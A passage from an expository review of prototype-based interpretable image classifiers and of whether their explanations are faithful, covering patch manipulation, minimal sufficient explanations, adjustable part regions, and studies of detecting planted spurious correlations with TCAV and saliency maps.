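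Baniecki and Biecek first trained ProtoViT normally on the 200 bird species. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar piece of an image from another collection and trained the network for ten more epochs (passes through the training data). One collection showed 13 bird species that were not among the 200, and the other showed cars. The accuracy on birds was:

| Backbone | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
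|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

At the highest of these accuracies, the loss from using cars was only 1.5 percentage points. In one explanation, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other matches paired blue feathers with blue paint.

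Prototypes of cars probably work so well for identifying species because a patch's similarities to about 2,000 prototypes describe it quite precisely, whatever the prototypes show. Distances to a few landmarks fix a position on a map in a similar way. The last layer can then learn which combinations of similarities belong to which species. If this is right, high accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful to people.

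The experiment does not show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless, because its prototypes were replaced deliberately, whereas normal training takes them from photographs of the right species. Anyone who saw whole cars in the explanation would know that something was wrong, but Baniecki and Biecek argue that small patches make the substitution harder to notice and that people readily find reasons why two patches match. For example, an orange patch of car beside an orange patch of bird looks like a sensible explanation, although nobody has checked that the network used the colour. PIP-Net is safe from this particular manipulation because it has no stored patches to replace.

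### What people conclude from the patches

If people tend to accept any plausible pair of patches, explanations could make them trust a network too much. *HIVE* (2021), a study with nearly 1,000 participants, tested this for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that use heat maps. The explanations led participants to trust even incorrect predictions. Participants could not reliably use the explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

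*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design of the study. Participants had to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which people do inconsistently. The study also assumed that every piece of an explanation makes sense by itself. It grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, although many prototype networks compare an image with all the prototypes and classify it using those scores.

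The objection to rating scales seems less damaging to the result about right and wrong predictions, because a prediction is either right or wrong. Hiding the similarity scores could matter more, because a participant who sees a head next to a similar head cannot tell whether the network scored the pair 1.4 or 4, and this difference might have helped the participant spot a doubtful prediction. But the scores would help only people who know what counts as high, and they would not have exposed the compression traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

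### Colour, texture or shape

Even when the rectangle is in the right place and the two patches look alike, the user can't tell which property the network matched, which is also a problem with saliency maps. If both patches show orange beaks, the network could have matched their colour, outline or contrast. The second patch helps somewhat, because the match probably doesn't depend on anything that differs between the two, but beaks of the same species differ very little.

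Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, try to separate the possibilities by changing one property at a time. They made five altered versions of each photograph:

- For hue, they shifted all the colours, so that a blue bird became purple.
- For saturation, they blended the photograph with a grey version of itself.
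- For contrast, they blended it with a uniform grey.
- For shape, they bent the image along a wave.
- For texture, they smoothed away fine detail.

They tuned the five changes so that each altered the network's activations by the same average amount. Otherwise, hue might have seemed more important than texture just because they had changed it more.

The importance of a property for one photograph is the original similarity $g$ minus the similarity $\hat{g}$ after the change, measured at the same grid position. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these differences over all the training photographs and give more weight to those in which the prototype is clearly present:

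$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k g_k\,(g_k - \hat{g}_k)}{\sum_k g_k}$$

If a change of hue lowers the similarity from 6 to 4 in one photograph and leaves it at 1 in another, the average drop, weighted by the original similarities, is (6 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 7, or about 1.7. An ordinary average would be 1, because it would count both photographs equally even though the second hardly contains the feature.

They applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes. Saturation and contrast usually had a moderate effect, while the effects of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes. Some results contradicted the obvious reading of a patch. Similarity to a prototype showing red webbed feet depended mainly on hue, although a person might think the webbing mattered. The most similar photographs of other species showed red feet without webbing. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue mattered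 little, and the closest matches in other species had dark and light stripes around the eye.

These checks against other photographs are convincing for the prototypes concerned, but a statistical check in the same paper is less convincing. Nauta and colleagues say a t-test confirmed that the scores did not differ between the training and test photographs, but they report extremely small p-values, which would normally indicate a difference.

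The method works with any prototype network without retraining, but somebody has to choose the properties. It therefore shares a limitation of TCAV on a small scale, since a property outside the list gets no score of its own. The five properties also overlap. For example, Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing away texture can slightly change shapes.

ProtoConcepts, which Ma, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), shows several training patches for each prototype instead of one. Its prototypes are regions of the activation space rather than single points, so many patches can belong to the same prototype. If the patches show a wing, a belly and a tail in the same shade of blue, the user can guess that the shared property is colour. This extends Chen and colleagues' idea without requiring a list of properties. It helps less when the patches share several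 properties. If they all show red heads of the same shape, for example, the user still can't tell whether the network matched the colour, the shape or both.

LucidPPN, by Pach, Rymarczyk and colleagues (2024), separates colour from shape and texture within the network. One branch receives a grey version of the photograph, the other handles colour, and the user can see how much each contributed to the match. This gives a firmer answer about colour than altering photographs afterwards, because the grey branch cannot use hue. But that branch still combines shape and texture, and separating them would require a further change to the network's design.

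### How many matches settle the prediction

A typical ProtoPNet explanation shows about ten prototypes, although the network computes its scores from all 2,000. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask whether the displayed matches are enough to determine the prediction. An abductive latent explanation (ALE) is a set of similarities such that any image sharing them must get the same predicted class, whatever its remaining similarities are.

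They illustrate the problem with an imaginary network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. (They gave the prototypes names only to make the example easier to follow.)

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in image A | Similarity in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
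| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image A scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the best match would show the royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8. Image B has the same best match with the same similarity, but it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor penguin. The two images therefore get the same explanation even though the network classifies them differently.

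To test whether a set of similarities is enough, Soria and colleagues consider the worst case. If the explanation lists the highest similarities, all the others must lie between 0 and the lowest one on the list. The prediction of class $c$ is guaranteed if, for every other class $k$,

$$\sum_j (w_{jc} - w_{jk})\,a_j > 0$$

for all permitted similarities $a_j$, where $w_{jc}$ is the weight of prototype $j$ for class $c$. If the sum fails for some class, they add the next highest similarity and try again.

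In image A, if the explanation includes only the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8, the other similarities could be anything up to 8. In the worst case, the first three are 8 and the crest is 0, which gives 216 for emperor and 120 for royal. If the explanation also includes the emperor's neck patch, with a similarity of 3, the remaining similarities cannot exceed 3. The worst case is then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the two similarities guarantee the prediction. The second one helps because it shows how weak the evidence for an emperor penguin is.

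Explanations of real networks need many more similarities. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. On average, an explanation needed 239 similarities for a bird photograph, 78 for a cat or dog and 25 for a car. Handwritten digits were the only images that needed fewer than ten, with an average of 8.8. Explanations of incorrect predictions needed more similarities than those of correct ones (352 compared with 217 for birds), so a very long explanation might be a warning that the network is wrong.

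They also tried to shorten the explanations by using the distances between prototypes. If a patch is 0.2 from one prototype and that prototype is 1.0 from another, the patch must be between 0.8 and 1.2 from the second, so one reported distance limits many others. This worked well for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, where the average explanation shrank from 41.4 similarities to 8.7 pairs of a patch and a prototype. It did not help with the birds, where correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average and incorrect ones needed all 98,000.

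The same researchers later extended the method to other designs. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, compared the average number of similarities needed for the bird photographs when the explanation lists the highest ones first:

| Network | Similarities needed |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 67 |
| TesNet | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 18 |

(A Gaussian ProtoPNet represents each prototype as a bell-shaped distribution instead of a point.) PIP-Net does well because most of its weights are zero, so most prototypes cannot affect a given class. Its average of 18 is still more than the roughly four prototypes in PIP-Net's own explanations, because those four account for the predicted class's score, while a guarantee must also rule out every other species. The number also varies widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 38 for PIP-Net.

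Soria and colleagues call nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations misleading because they are too short to guarantee the prediction. This seems harsh, because a short explanation can be a useful summary without being a proof, and a user who wants the complete calculation can inspect all 2,000 similarities. The guarantee must also cover combinations of similarities that no photograph may ever produce, so the number needed in practice could be lower. Still, a user may reasonably think that ten good matches settle the prediction, when usually nobody can guarantee that they do.

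A longer list also does not make any single match easier to understand. An ALE guarantees that certain similarities lead to a certain class, but not that a similarity of 8 to a beak prototype has anything to do with beaks. Soria and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method does not link prototypes to human concepts.

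## What do fixed-size patches leave out, and do adjustable regions restore it?

A ProtoPNet uses one prototype size, chosen before training, for every part of every class. Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues object in *Beyond Patches* (AAAI 2026) that meaningful parts come in many sizes. If a patch covers only a few bars of a car's radiator grille, several prototypes may match different pieces of the grille without any representing the whole, and the explanation then shows nearly the same picture several times. A patch can also be too small to interpret, since a few black feathers could come from almost anywhere on a bird.

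Patches can be too large as well. Elhadri and colleagues show prototypes from a ProtoPNet that distinguishes neighbourhoods with low house prices from those with high ones. Each patch contains several things, so a user can't tell which of them affected the prediction. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that diseased regions in chest X-rays vary so much in size that any single patch size will be wrong for some of them.

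Fixed patches leave context out of the explanation more than out of the network, because the receptive field of a grid position extends far beyond its own square. In *This actually looks like that* (2024), a ProtoPNet trained on retinal images learned prototypes that covered almost the entire retina. Unlike most repairs, the paper's own network, Proto-BagNet, limits the receptive field to a small area, so the displayed patch contains everything that could have influenced the match. This makes the display more trustworthy, but a prototype can no longer represent anything larger than its patch.

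### What the best match cannot express

A different size would not solve every problem. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes ProtoPNet, each prototype contributes a single score, which comes from its best-matching location. Suppose that a photograph has only two patches and that a prototype shows a headlight:

| Photograph | Similarity of patch 1 | Similarity of patch 2 | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
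| One headlight | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two headlights | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The last layer receives a 5 in both cases, so it cannot use the number of headlights. A sum would distinguish the two photographs, but it would also let many weak matches score as high as one strong match.

Taking the maximum also discards the arrangement of the parts. If a second prototype shows a grille, a car with the headlight on the left and the grille on the right gets the same two scores as a car with those positions swapped. Elhadri and colleagues list both limitations and add that these networks cannot represent a hierarchy in which small parts belong to larger ones.

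The backbone can partly compensate for this, because the vector for one headlight may carry information about another headlight nearby. A prototype could in principle represent "a headlight with a second one beside it". The network could then tell the two photographs apart, but the user would still see a patch containing one headlight.

Fixed-size patches also misrepresent properties of the whole image, such as blur or lighting. If a prototype responds to blur with a similarity of about 5 at every position, the maximum is also about 5, and the network can use that score to detect blur. But the explanation will highlight whichever position scores slightly higher, perhaps a branch or a wing tip. ProtoPool could not use the blur at all, because its scoring discounts anything that matches equally well everywhere.

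### Parts that can move

Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021), in *Deformable ProtoPNet*, divide each prototype into four or nine parts, arranged in a 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 pattern. When the network compares the prototype with an image, each part can shift away from its usual place. A bird's head and wing can therefore match the same prototype whether the bird is upright or bending down. The similarity is

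$$g = \max_{a,b}\ \sum_{m,n} p_{m,n}\cdot z_{\,a+m+\Delta_1,\ b+n+\Delta_2}$$

Here $(a,b)$ is the centre of the prototype on the grid, $(m,n)$ is a part's usual position relative to that centre, and $p_{m,n}$ is that part's vector. The network predicts the shifts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ from the image, and $z$ is the image's vector at the shifted position. All vectors have the same length, chosen so that a perfect match on every part scores 1. In a prototype with four parts, each part can contribute up to 0.25, so three perfect matches and one part with no similarity give 0.75.

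The accuracy figures, on uncropped bird photographs, let us separate the effect of movement from the other changes that Donnelly and colleagues made:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | 3 × 3, rigid | 3 × 3, movable | 2 × 2, rigid | 2 × 2, movable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 70.3% | 67.9% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 74.3% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 79.2% | 79.6% |
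| DenseNet-161 | 75.4% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 81.2% |

With VGG16, movement greatly improved the accuracy of the 3 × 3 prototypes, but the rigid 2 × 2 prototypes were even more accurate. Across all seven backbones in the paper, movement changed the accuracy of the 2 × 2 version by between −0.3 and +0.4 points. Most of the improvement over ProtoPNet therefore came from other changes, such as the new similarity measure or the changes to the training loss.

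Movable parts let a prototype's arrangement change, but not the number or size of its parts. The user sees each part as a square of fixed size, 16 pixels wide for a 224-pixel image with a 14 × 14 grid. The explanation now shows where each part moved, but the formula has no penalty for the distance, so the score doesn't depend on whether the arrangement was normal. The network still takes the maximum over all centres, so a second bird adds nothing to the score. Donnelly and colleagues also report that all prototypes share the same shifts at a given position, and that some parts match image regions that mean something different to a person.

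### Regions that can grow, and earlier layers

*XProtoNet* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) lets the region vary in size and shape. The network diagnoses diseases from chest X-rays. For each prototype, it predicts an occurrence map, which marks the area where the sign of the disease appears, and combines the evidence from that whole area instead of using only the best position. Without further constraints, the map could cover the entire X-ray. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022), one training loss prevents this by keeping the area small, and another requires the map to shift or stretch with the image.

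An adjustable region suits an enlarged heart much better than a 32-pixel square does, but it does not automatically allow counting. If a network averages over the marked area, two equally clear spots give the same result as one.

ProtoViT, a vision transformer, builds each prototype from up to four small patches. According to Elhadri and colleagues, it filters out irrelevant patches, so prototypes can vary in size and shape. Each patch still has a fixed size, however, so a prototype can cover no more than the area of four patches.

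*MCPNet*, by Wang, Wang and Chiu, relaxes a different constraint by taking prototypes from several layers instead of only the last feature map. It divides each layer's activations into small groups, for example of 32, and uses a training loss to make the groups respond to different things. Each group's prototype is the direction along which its activations vary most across the dataset, with strong activations given more weight. Prototypes from early layers represented colours such as white or brown, and those from later layers represented parts of animals.

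MCPNet collects an image's responses to all prototypes into a profile and picks the class whose average profile is closest, instead of using a weighted sum at the end. With ResNet-50, it reached 80.2% accuracy on the birds, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary network, but it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on two datasets with broader classes. When learning new animals from five photographs each, it reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for the ordinary network using the same matching rule.

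Colour prototypes address a gap in ProtoPNet, whose users have to guess whether a patch matched by colour. But Wang and colleagues also take the maximum over positions, so a small white patch can produce the same response as an entirely white picture. The response to a "white" prototype therefore still indicates little about the overall lighting.

### Prototypes that repeat each other

ProtoPNet fixes the number of prototypes as well as their size, and nothing forces the ten prototypes of a class to differ. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measure how much the prototypes repeat each other. For each prototype of the correct class, they draw a fixed-size box around its best match in the image. For each pair of boxes, they divide the area of overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. The distinctiveness score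 is 1 minus the average of these ratios, so it is 0% when all the boxes coincide and 100% when none overlap.

With five prototypes per class and a large vision transformer as the backbone, ProtoPNet scored 12.0% on the birds. Deformable ProtoPNet scored 10.3%, so letting the parts of a prototype move did not stop different prototypes from covering the same area. ProtoPool scored 89.6%.

Zhu and colleagues' own network scored 94.5%. It learns each class's prototypes by clustering. It removes background patches, divides the remaining patches roughly evenly among the prototypes, and moves each prototype towards the average of its patches. It then fixes the prototypes and adapts the backbone to them. Its accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 88.2% for ProtoPNet with the same backbone.

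The equal shares prevent one prototype from taking all the patches, but real parts differ in size. A bird's eye occupies far fewer patches than its wing, so the eye may have to share a prototype with something else. The score also measures only location, so a prototype for a beak's colour and another for its shape would count as repetitive, although they give the user different information.

In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the repetition to the usual classification loss. Late in training, this loss pushes the vectors of a class towards their average, because this makes the classes easier to separate. Prototypes that follow these vectors then end up in the same place. Their alternative, AMP, requires the prototypes of each class to be perpendicular to each other at every step of training. (The set of all such arrangements is called a Stiefel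 manifold.) Earlier networks, such as TesNet, only penalised prototypes for not being perpendicular.

AMP also learns how many prototypes each class needs. If $u_k$ is prototype number $k$ of a class and $z$ is the vector at a grid position, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k \sigma_k\, \max_{\text{positions}}\, (u_k \cdot z)^2$$

Each class starts with ten prototypes, and a training penalty drives many of the weights $\sigma_k$ to exactly zero. Bird photographs typically ended up with three active prototypes and car photographs with four, so the explanations are much shorter than ProtoPNet's.

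Perpendicular prototypes cannot be identical, but they can still respond at the same position. AMP therefore has one loss that penalises overlapping heat maps and another that penalises diffuse ones. The perpendicular arrangement seems to matter most. Removing it lowered accuracy on the birds from 88.4% to 85.2%, while removing the overlap loss lowered it by only 0.3 points. Because its formula takes a maximum, AMP, like Zhu and colleagues' network, still cannot count how many times a prototype appears.

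### How PCMNet learns its parts

In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi and colleagues propose PCMNet, a network that replaces patches with masks it learns without part labels. At each position of the feature map, the masks give weights that sum to 1 across $K$ parts and a remainder. A position on a headlight might have a weight of 0.9 for one part, 0.05 for another and 0.05 for the remainder. To describe a part, the network multiplies the feature map by that part's mask, applies a further layer and averages the result over all positions. This produces one vector per part, whether the part is a large grille or a small light.

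Several losses require each part to be compact, to appear in at least some images, and to have a mask that shifts, rotates and scales with the image. A further loss, new in this paper, gives each part a centre in the activation space. It penalises part vectors that lie more than 0.3 from their centre and pairs of centres that lie less than 1.5 apart. The 0.3 margin allows a part to vary between classes, such as between round and square headlights.

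The second step turns parts into what the paper calls concepts. For each class and each part, PCMNet clusters the vectors from the training images, and the average of each cluster becomes a concept. For example, if a car model comes with two kinds of grille, the clustering may find two clusters for its front. Nobody sets the number of clusters in advance. PCMNet produced 3,092 concepts for 196 kinds of car, while a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class would have 1,960 prototypes.

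Finally, the network measures the cosine similarity between each part of a new image and each concept for that part, and a linear classifier adds up the results. A penalty on the size of the classifier's weights drives many of them to zero, so each class depends on only a few concepts.

Merging similar concepts would make the complete list easier to inspect, but it lowers accuracy. On the cars, accuracy fell from 90.2% with 3,092 concepts to 86.2% with 1,657 and 74.7% with 454.

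PCMNet's masks handle part size better than a larger patch would, but they don't capture how many times a part appears. A second, identical headlight would lengthen the part's vector without changing its direction much, and cosine similarity ignores length.

### Accuracy and the size of the input

PCMNet's accuracy was 90.2% on the cars and 85.1% on the birds. In the same comparison, PIP-Net reached 86.5% and 82.0%, and ProtoPNet reached 84.5% and 81.5%. ProtoViT was more accurate than PCMNet on both datasets, with 91.8% and 85.3%, but it uses a transformer backbone, while PCMNet uses ResNet-50.

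Alehdaghi and colleagues enlarged PCMNet's images to 488 × 488 pixels, 4.7 times as many pixels as in the original ProtoPNet's 224 × 224 images. Larger images show finer detail, which matters for telling similar birds or cars apart. Neither version of the paper gives the input size of the networks it compares PCMNet with.

The operation counts are indirect evidence that the image sizes may have been similar. The paper lists 17.4 billion operations per image for PCMNet and 18.4 billion for ProtoPNet, and the two networks have about the same number of weights. A convolutional network needs roughly 4.7 times as many operations for 4.7 times as many pixels, so ProtoPNet's figure would be surprisingly high for a small image. But the accuracy figures may come from different runs than the operation counts.

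One figure in the comparison looks misplaced. The table gives MCPNet 80.15% on the cars, but Wang and colleagues report the same number for the birds and did not test cars. A longer version of *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) also gives two different results for PCMNet on the cars, 88.7% in one table and 87.5% in another. I would therefore not read much into a lead of one or two points.

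The paper's internal comparisons are more informative because they change one component at a time. Adding the part-centre loss to an existing part-discovery network raised accuracy on cars from 81.2% to 87.8%. That network already had adjustable regions, so the improvement came from making the regions more consistent.

### Covering up the evidence

The paper's main result is about occlusion, where something hides part of the object. For each network, Alehdaghi and colleagues found the centre of the most strongly activated patch or mask, covered a rectangle around it that took up 10%, 20% or 30% of the image, and classified the picture again. They report that with 30% covered, PCMNet was 7.2 percentage points more accurate than the patch-based networks.

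They attribute this to the variety of PCMNet's parts. If the rectangle hides a car's grille, the wheels and lights remain visible. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

PCMNet already led ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on uncovered images, by 3.1 to 5.7 points depending on the dataset and the network. Occlusion therefore probably adds between 1.5 and 4 points to that lead.

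Randomly erasing parts of the training images may also have helped PCMNet. The longer version of the paper mentions this step, but neither version mentions it for the other networks. Sacha and colleagues found that covering random rectangles during training made an ordinary ProtoPNet much less sensitive to changes elsewhere in the image. A fair test would train all the networks with the same random erasing.

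The rectangles were also centred at a different place for each network. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove each network's best evidence, but some networks may have lost more of the object than others. A complementary test could cover the same labelled part, such as the bird's head, for every network. The occlusion test also left out ProtoViT, the most accurate competitor, which can use prototypes of different shapes.

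### Faithfulness and human understanding

Alehdaghi and colleagues measure faithfulness by removing the most important concepts from the calculation and recording how far accuracy drops. On the cars, removing one concept lowered accuracy by 59.3 points for PCMNet, 9.3 for ProtoPNet and 9.4 for PIP-Net. Removing five lowered it by 91.7, 80.1 and 93.2 points, respectively.

They treat a larger drop as better. A large drop shows that the concept mattered, but a small drop need not mean that the explanation is unfaithful. If a network spreads its decision evenly over ten prototypes and the explanation shows all ten, removing one should have little effect. Results in the longer version suggest that the measure partly reflects how concentrated the decision is. With four parts instead of eight, the drop after removing one concept rose from 59.3 to 80.0 points, while accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.5%.

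The measure also covers only the last step of the network. It can show that the classifier relied on a "headlight" concept, but not that the vector for this concept came from the headlight. PCMNet's masks lie on a feature map, so wide receptive fields can misplace them, just as they can misplace ProtoPNet's rectangles. Checking a mask would require changing the pixels outside it, as Sacha and colleagues did with rectangles.

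Jia and colleagues report deletion scores on the bird images of 3.45 for AMP and 6.20 for ProtoPNet, where lower is better. Without perpendicular prototypes, AMP scored 4.95. This difference supports using distinct prototypes, but it is not evidence about adjustable regions, because each AMP prototype still takes its score from one position.

There is even less evidence about human understanding. Alehdaghi and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. PCMNet produces no words, so they came up with names such as "lofty fenders" and "shiny metal grille" themselves to describe the highlighted regions. Jia and colleagues asked 50 people to judge how distinct the parts were, whether the evidence was sufficient and whether the explanation was free of clutter. AMP did better than ProtoPNet and TesNet. But people can find an explanation clear without being able to predict what the network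 will do or notice when it is wrong.

The case for adjustable regions is strongest where the size of the evidence varies widely, as in X-rays. On images of birds and cars, researchers have mostly measured accuracy, and much of the improvement came from changes other than the adjustable regions. A mask over a whole grille is probably easier to understand than five patches of it, but none of these experiments tested that.

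### Evidence from outside the parts

PCMNet's classifier does not rely on the parts alone. Its class scores are

$$o = W_1^\top z + W_2^\top g + b$$

where $z$ contains the similarities to the concepts and $g$ contains 512 activations from the remainder, the area that belongs to none of the parts. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights and $b$ is a constant. The remainder includes the background as well as any piece of the object that the masks left out. PCMNet does not compare $g$ with any concept, and the penalty that keeps the explanation short applies only to $W_1$.

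Alehdaghi and colleagues add the remainder to keep features that are too rare to become parts. Their examples are the cargo area of a few vehicles and the webbed feet of albatrosses. In the longer version, they test how much each source of evidence can achieve:

| Features available to the classifier | Cars | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Parts only | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| Remainder only | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Both | 87.5% | 86.0% |

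The remainder alone identifies almost four in five cars correctly, so a list of parts can leave out some of what determines the score, and for some images it could leave out a lot. The full network may not rely on the remainder that heavily, though, because the parts contain much of the same information.

Suppose most training photographs of one car model came from the same showroom. The masks would probably assign the shiny floor to the remainder, and the classifier could use it through $W_2$. An explanation made of grilles and headlights would still look reasonable. A user can at least calculate from the formula how much of a score came from the remainder, and a large share would be a reason to investigate. To show what the remainder contains, Alehdaghi and colleagues return to square patches, as in ProtoPNet and PIP-Net.

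A developer who wants every contribution to pass through a part could leave out the remainder, but the model would score 1.3 points lower on the cars and 1.5 lower on the birds. Even then, the showroom floor could influence the vectors inside the masks through their receptive fields.

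## Can these explanations reveal a bias that nobody suspected?

To test whether an explanation can expose an unsuspected bias, researchers need a network whose bias they know and a user who doesn't know it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such networks and used them to test TCAV, four kinds of saliency map, and a method that finds the training images that most influenced a prediction. The team included Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV.

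In one hypothetical case, an engineer receives a trained ResNet-50 for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag that appears in some of the images. The engineer doesn't know about this problem and has to decide whether the network is fit for use.

### Planting a shortcut

The team used three tasks, which were to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (in five categories from infancy to after puberty), grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added an artefact to the training images of a single class, either a tag with a hospital's name, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

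A network trained on such images might still ignore the artefact, so the team measured how much each network relied on it. They took images without the artefact that the network did not assign to the artefact's class, added the artefact, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. For artefact $c$ and class $j$, this spurious score is

$$SC = P(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with } c \mid \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without } c)$$

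If adding a tag to 100 hand X-rays changes 90 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The team called a network biased if its score was above 0.85 for one artefact, and clean if its score was below 0.1 for every artefact and every class. These thresholds exclude networks that rely only partly on an artefact. A method that fails on the strongly biased networks would probably do no better on networks with a weaker bias.

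They then made three comparisons:

| Measure | Explanations from | Compared with | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Biased network, images with the artefact | An ideal explanation that marks only the artefact | The method finds a shortcut that the user knows about |
| Cause for concern | Biased network, images without the artefact | Clean network, the same images | The user gets no warning of an unknown shortcut |
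| False alarm | Clean network, images with the artefact | Biased network, the same images | The method may blame an artefact that the network ignores |

The test of saliency maps used a standard measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. On hand X-rays with a tag, the maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to the ideal map, but with a blurred background the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. The maps also gave false alarms. When a clean network received an X-ray with a tag, its maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map that marked only the tag.

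The cause-for-concern results are less clear than the paper suggests. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four kinds of map had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 between biased and clean networks, which is weak by the team's own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but maps from two clean networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, so a user could not treat an unusual map as a warning.

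### TCAV with and without the right concept

For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. A radiologist marked them in the example images. For the dogs, the concepts included colour, head type and ear shape. The team fitted 100 linear classifiers for each concept and compared the resulting TCAV scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

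When the researchers included the artefact among the concepts they tested, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but struggled to detect the blur. The tag and stripes results agree with the original caption experiment, where Kim and colleagues also tested a concept they had planted. When the researchers tested only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between biased and clean networks for any of the three artefacts.

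That last result does not prove that the scores were the same, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference. If each network contributed only six scores, for example, the two cumulative distributions would have to differ by at least five sixths at some point to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on pooled scores also ignores which concept each score belongs to. If the score for "wrist" rose from 0.3 to 0.8 while the score for a finger joint fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the test would detect no change.

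A more sensitive test might therefore find that a hidden tag slightly alters the scores for wrists and finger joints. But this would be of little use to the engineer, because she has only one network and doesn't know what its scores would have been without the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than saliency maps. A comparison of average scores supports this conclusion, but it is the least secure of their findings about TCAV. They found no significant difference between clean and biased networks on the false-alarm measure and took this as a good sign, although by their own definition similar explanations are a bad sign.

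### Would people reject the biased network?

The team also recruited 200 people to judge networks that recognised dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group that the network might rely on an artefact and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Biased network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Biased network, warning |
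|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The biased network's median rating fell below the midpoint only among people who received both the warning and TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is the only one of the methods that works, and only when the user knows about the artefact.

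The table supports a slightly milder conclusion, that TCAV seems to have made people hesitate, though not enough to reject the biased network. Without a warning, people who saw TCAV scores gave that network a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale, while people without explanations gave it a 4, a statistically significant difference. With or without the warning, people who saw TCAV scores rated the biased network one point below the clean one. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have worked mainly by making people stricter, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

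A participant could also have given a lower rating without identifying the artefact. And if the unwarned participants saw a chart that included a score for the artefact, the researchers had already done the hardest part for them by thinking of the concept, which the engineer in the example would have to do herself.

Only about a quarter of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. Experienced developers might do better, especially if they know which artefacts are common in their data.

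### Biases that only a classifier can see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a simple task with two shapes, they compared ideal saliency maps with maps of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure did not distinguish a perfect method from a useless one. This problem may depend on the images or on how the maps are prepared, because Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between two images of random noise.

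Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a second classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 biased networks and 100 clean ones from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict, from a single explanation, whether the network was biased. They then tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. Its accuracy on this test is the explainer divergence score, so a score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance.

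The idea comes from information theory. With an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$
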